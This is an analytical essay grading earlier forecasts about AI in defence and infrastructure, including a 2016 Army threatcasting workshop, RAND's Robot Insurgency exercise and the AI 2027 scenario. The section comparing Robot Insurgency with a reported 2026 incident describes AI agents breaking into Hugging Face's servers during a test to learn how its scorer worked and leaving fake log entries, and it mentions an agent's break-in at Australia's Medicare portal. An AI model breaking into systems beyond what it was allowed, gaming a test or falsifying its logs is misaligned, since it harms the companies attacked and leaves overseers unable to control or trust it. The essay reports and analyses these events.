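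Organisers also need a comparison group that reads the same briefing and discusses it for the same length of time without playing. If that group's scores improve just as much, the role-play added nothing to the reading and discussion. Four questions are too few to tell skill from luck, even with 64 people answering them, because a single surprising event would affect everyone's score. Organisers would have to collect questions from many exercises, and include some that resolve within months so that the results can be used to improve the next exercise before 2028.

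## How well have earlier forecasts held up?

Earlier forecasts about AI in defence and infrastructure identified real weaknesses, but were often wrong about when they would matter and how much harm they would cause. At least some of the dates in three of these forecasts have now arrived: a 2016 US Army workshop that looked ahead to 2026, RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, and the scenario *AI 2027*.

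### A workshop that looked ahead to 2026

In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at West Point, brought 25 people together for two days to imagine cyber threats ten years ahead. Most worked for the Army, but the group also included people from the New York police and Citigroup, and a writer of X-Men comics. Johnson describes the method, called threatcasting, in *A Widening Attack Plain*.

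Participants heard seven presentations on subjects such as supply chains, terrorism and how people perceive threats. They split into teams, and each team rolled dice to pick one idea from each presentation, then combined the seven ideas into a story about one person facing a threat in a particular place. The teams then worked backwards from 2026 and listed "gates" (actions the Army could take) and "flags" (events outside the Army's control that would show a future was approaching). The workshop produced 14 futures, and the organisers looked for recurring themes.

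Johnson writes that no single future is correct and that the value lies in the patterns. However, because of the dice rolls, every team had to use something from every presentation. If supply chains appear in many of the stories, that is partly because every team heard from a supply-chain expert. The recurring themes are therefore weaker evidence than 14 independent forecasts would be.

### Eight warning events

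The workshop listed about two dozen flags, without probabilities and mostly without definitions. The table grades eight of them as of early December 2026.

| Warning event | Grade |
|---|---|
| Hacking makes people question an election's legitimacy | Happened, 2016 |
| Attackers turn a harmless product to harmful use | Happened, 2016 |
| The United States reverses its net neutrality rules | Happened, 2017 |
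| A fully autonomous weapon kills in war | Partly |
| Pressure to remove human oversight becomes insurmountable | Partly |
| Responsibility for driving shifts from the person to the car | Partly |
| Someone dies because of a hacked automated vehicle | No confirmed public case |
| US cyber forces become a separate military service | Not happened |

The three clear hits all came within 16 months of the workshop. News of Russian hacking against the Democratic Party had broken before the workshop met, and by December 2016 the Associated Press was reporting the US government's detailed account. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked home cameras and other devices, to cut off access to Twitter and other large sites. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission voted to repeal net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. One team remarked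 during the workshop that some flags had already happened. The hits therefore show that the participants followed the news, but are little evidence of ten-year foresight.

The net neutrality case also contradicts the method's claim that a flag "cannot be undone". The commission restored the rules in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down again in January 2025.

The evidence on autonomous killing is ambiguous. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a link to their operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while acting alone. According to a more recent headline in Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*, a former Ukrainian adviser thinks drones still lack full autonomy.

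Pressure to reduce human oversight is easier to document. Army Cyber Command's staff regularly ask whether an agent can do a task on its own or whether "a human should check", according to MeriTalk. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said at the same event that the service could not shy away from the technology "because of potential fears". C4ISRNET's *Watch live* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems. But the command says people still oversee all its agents' work.

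Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, and make a company responsible instead. The government did not expect to put the act fully into effect until 2027. In Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. No hacker was involved. Researchers had taken control of a moving Jeep remotely in 2015, so the workshop was right that such an attack was possible. But a demonstration is weak evidence of how often criminals will try it.

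A separate cyber service remains a proposal after an amendment to create one narrowly failed in June (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). Two think tanks had just estimated that the service would need at least 20,000 active-duty personnel and $10 billion to $11 billion, most of which the Pentagon already spends on cyber forces (Military Times, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*).

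The workshop correctly expected new technology to change how the military is organised, but it predicted the wrong change. The United States did create a new service in 2019, but it was for space. It may also establish a command for autonomous weapons by October 2027, under a plan reported in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Senate's defence bill would authorise such a command, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, but support in the House is uncertain.

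Counting each partial hit as half gives a score of 4.5 out of eight. A different choice of flags would give a different score, and some of these were likely to occur whatever happened to AI. For example, the list included a global recession, which had happened about once a decade since the 1970s and happened again in 2020 with the pandemic.

### Is efficiency easy to hack?

One claim from the workshop was that "efficiency is easy to hack". Attackers who know what an automated system is designed to achieve can use that goal against it.

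In one of the 14 futures, terrorists take over millions of smart refrigerators around New York and make them order milk at premium prices. Delivery software gives these profitable orders priority, which delays spare parts for the radiation scanners at a port. With two of its three scanners broken, the port falls back on checking a few containers by hand, and a radioactive bomb gets through. The attackers can see into the delivery system but cannot change it, and they don't need to, because its owners have already set it to favour orders like theirs.

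This kind of manipulation has worked on a small scale. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report a false attack on the White House, and US share prices briefly fell by about 1%. In 2020 an artist in Berlin pulled a cart of 99 phones along empty streets, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. No publicly known attack has used such manipulation to cause harm on the scale described in the refrigerator story.

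The claim is also about spare capacity. If each of three scanners is out of service on 5% of days, independently of the others, at least two will be out on about 0.7% of days, or fewer than three days a year. A manager who stops keeping spare parts at the port saves money the rest of the year, but an attacker can wait for a day when at least two scanners are out. In the story, the scanners tend to fail together when the temperature is around freezing, which makes such days more common and easier to predict.

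The NotPetya attack of June 2017 came closest to confirming the workshop's fears. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and halted terminals run by the shipping company Maersk, including one in New Jersey. The workshop's supply-chain expert had warned that a small firm at the edge of a network could bring down the whole network. But NotPetya wiped computers, and the attackers did not need to know what Maersk's software was optimising. The slogan therefore helps explain why an attack spreads and does so much damage, but it is a poor guide to how attackers get in. Efficiency can also help defenders, since a company that updates its machines automatically can fix a security flaw sooner.

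### Did attack and defence stay in balance?

The participants expected hacking to "scale linearly", with attack and defence staying "at their current balance". They added a note asking whether this was a good assumption.

The linear part of the forecast was wrong, at least for AI. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the length of cyber task that models can complete has doubled every few months. The balance between attackers and defenders is harder to measure. Google's security company Mandiant found that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw, measured from the release of its fix, fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. A defender who still takes a month to install fixes is clearly more exposed than before. However, the figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and defenders now use AI to find flaws too. The balance has probably shifted most against small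 operators, which have no one to install the fixes.

The workshop's prediction that attacks would require little expertise held up better. The free tool that attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in 2026 automated much of the attack.

### A fictional rogue AI and a real one

Robot Insurgency, RAND's exercise about AI agents attacking the United States, is easier to compare with events because something similar happened within about 15 months of its first run, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

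| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2025 to early 2026 | July 11–13, 2026 |
| Targets | Vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems around the world | One company's servers |
| Harm | 26 deaths in Los Angeles and disruption across the country | Stolen private software; no reported deaths or physical damage |
| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |
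| Time until someone identified AI agents as the cause | About a week | Nine days |

The scenario greatly overstated the scale and the harm. Its timing is harder to judge. Smith and colleagues say that the exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, which would include July 2026 for exercises played in spring 2025, but they date this scenario to late 2025 and early 2026.

The similar times to attribution are partly a coincidence, because in the exercise the US government identifies the agents, whereas in July OpenAI identified them while Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it. The players had anticipated that the government would depend on network owners for information, and they wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Attribution can also take much longer. OpenAI took 83 days to report its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

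In the exercise, the agents do not communicate, so the players wanted experts who could work out a rogue AI's intentions. In July, by contrast, investigators had tens of thousands of messages from the agents involved and much of their written reasoning. Some log entries were fake, but a developer's records can evidently make an AI's motives easier to study than the scenario assumed.

### Grading a scenario for usefulness

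Robot Insurgency was a game scenario rather than a prediction, so its errors about scale should not count heavily against it. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of being entirely right. If organisers were graded on accuracy, they would leave out the details that give players something to decide. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because the danger could be very large, though they said it was unclear what form it might take.

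It is fairer to judge the exercise by whether it prepared people for decisions that later came up. It did well on attribution and on the need to work with private companies. But the players all advised the president, and the decisions that could have prevented the July attack were up to OpenAI staff, who had warnings and kept the test running. A better version would begin inside the AI company, several weeks before the attack.

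By the same test, one of the 2016 futures has held up well. In it, hospitals use robots to manage patients' pain, and a compromised chip makes the robots hurt people. The regulator wants the robots switched off, but the hospitals no longer have enough trained staff or drugs to treat pain without them. The participants asked which skills people must keep in case the machines fail, and suggested a minimum level of human backup for critical systems. Cybersecurity agencies now give infrastructure operators similar advice about manual control.

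Almost any story contains some lesson, so calling one useful can become an excuse. Organisers can guard against this by writing down beforehand which decisions they hope to improve, then checking a year later whether anyone decided differently. There seems to be no public evidence that a government or company changed its plans because of Robot Insurgency.

### *AI 2027* on defence

*AI 2027* deserves a stricter test because the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a timeline of what might happen. The forecasters called their entries through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the later ones.

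In the late-2026 entry, the Department of Defense "quietly begins" to contract directly with OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and the procurement process slow integration.

The contracts came about a year and a half earlier and more publicly than forecast. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won similar ones a month later. OpenAI published terms of a later agreement on its blog, according to ScatterAI's *OpenAI Signs Defense Contract With the Department of War* (2026), and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic went to court.

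The potential value of the department's AI contracts also grew faster than "begins" suggests. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) puts it at $90.7 billion in 2026, or 98.9% of the federal total, up from $4.3 billion in 2024. That is a 21-fold increase, although Brookings gives a rise of 1,605%, or about 17-fold. Potential value is the most the contracts could be worth, so actual spending may be far lower.

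The claim about slow integration is partly right. The delays in bringing ChatGPT to the Pentagon's chatbot portal and new models to its classified networks fit it. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that a House bill would set up a faster process for approving and deploying AI models. But the portal gained users very quickly, and the Maven targeting system was already in use in the war with Iran. The forecast gives no number for "slow", so the scenario's defenders and critics can both count it in their favor.

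Most of its other defence entries concern 2027. In February the Pentagon recognises OpenBrain's newest model as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. In May the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain requires security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models. In August the president wonders whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks, and the White House considers using emergency powers to take data centres from weaker companies and give them to OpenBrain.

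It is too early to grade these entries, but two of the issues in them arose in early 2026. Claude was running inside Maven during the war with Iran, and Hegseth proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology. In the scenario, these questions become urgent once AI is approaching superhuman ability, but the Pentagon faced them with much weaker models. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest. If he is right, forecasts that date military integration by model ability will tend to put it too late.

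### The forecasters' own grades

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, a change that the scenario expected to take eight months would take just over 12 months.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI automates all coding in early 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, these milestones would take about 32 and 51 months, arriving in December 2027 and mid-2029. This matches the range in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The 65% figure depends on how the forecasters combine their predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median is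 84%, but the forecasters consider these higher figures less reliable.

One large error was the estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project says the estimate was too high because the group had not yet seen a METR study that found AI made experienced developers slower. But someone who appears to be one of the forecasters says in a comment on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue is ahead of the scenario.

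The 65% figure does not justify postponing the defence entries, because it comes from measures such as test scores and company finances, and none of the published figures measures military use. It also covers only 2025, and AI's cyber abilities have improved very quickly since then. The forecasters' individual medians for the arrival of fully automated coding ranged from 2028 to 2030, so 2027 was not their central estimate.

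### How expert panels have done

Expert panels have tended to underestimate progress on AI tests. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected a score of about 13%, but the best model reached 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave an average probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, gave 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On the Brier scale, where 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is the worst possible, the experts' forecast scored 0.84 and the superforecasters' scored 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

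Longer-range forecasts have been unstable. In their review, Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart. Nobody can check either date yet, but they cannot both be close to the truth. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to measure how reliable its forecasters are.

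Published scorecards give only limited evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, or 57% if partial hits count as half. But its own writers chose and graded these mostly yes-or-no predictions, so the percentage depends on how bold the predictions were. A forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay on AI as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as unresolved. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. This error matters for infrastructure because attackers can use such models without a developer watching.

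### Which errors recur

Errors about capability have gone in both directions. The panels expected too little progress on mathematics, and *AI 2027* expected too much in 2025.

Whether forecasts of adoption are too early or too late seems to depend on whether the AI needs new equipment. Participants in the 2016 workshop imagined that driverless trucks would be commonplace by 2025, and in the same month Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. Both dates were much too early. But the Pentagon adopted commercial language models, which ran on computers it already had, sooner than forecast in the scenario.

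Forecasts of consequences have been the most consistently wrong, usually because they were too dramatic. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy, though the blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected US limits on chip exports in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Forecasters have also overlooked less dramatic problems, such as a contract dispute between the Pentagon and a supplier, or a test that nobody stopped.

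This pattern comes from a handful of well-known forecasts, some of which deliberately described disasters. A forecast of a disaster may have been reasonable even if the disaster has not happened yet. If a planner thinks the yearly chance of a deadly attack by AI agents is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, one year without an attack lowers the probability that the higher figure is right only from 50% to about 48%.
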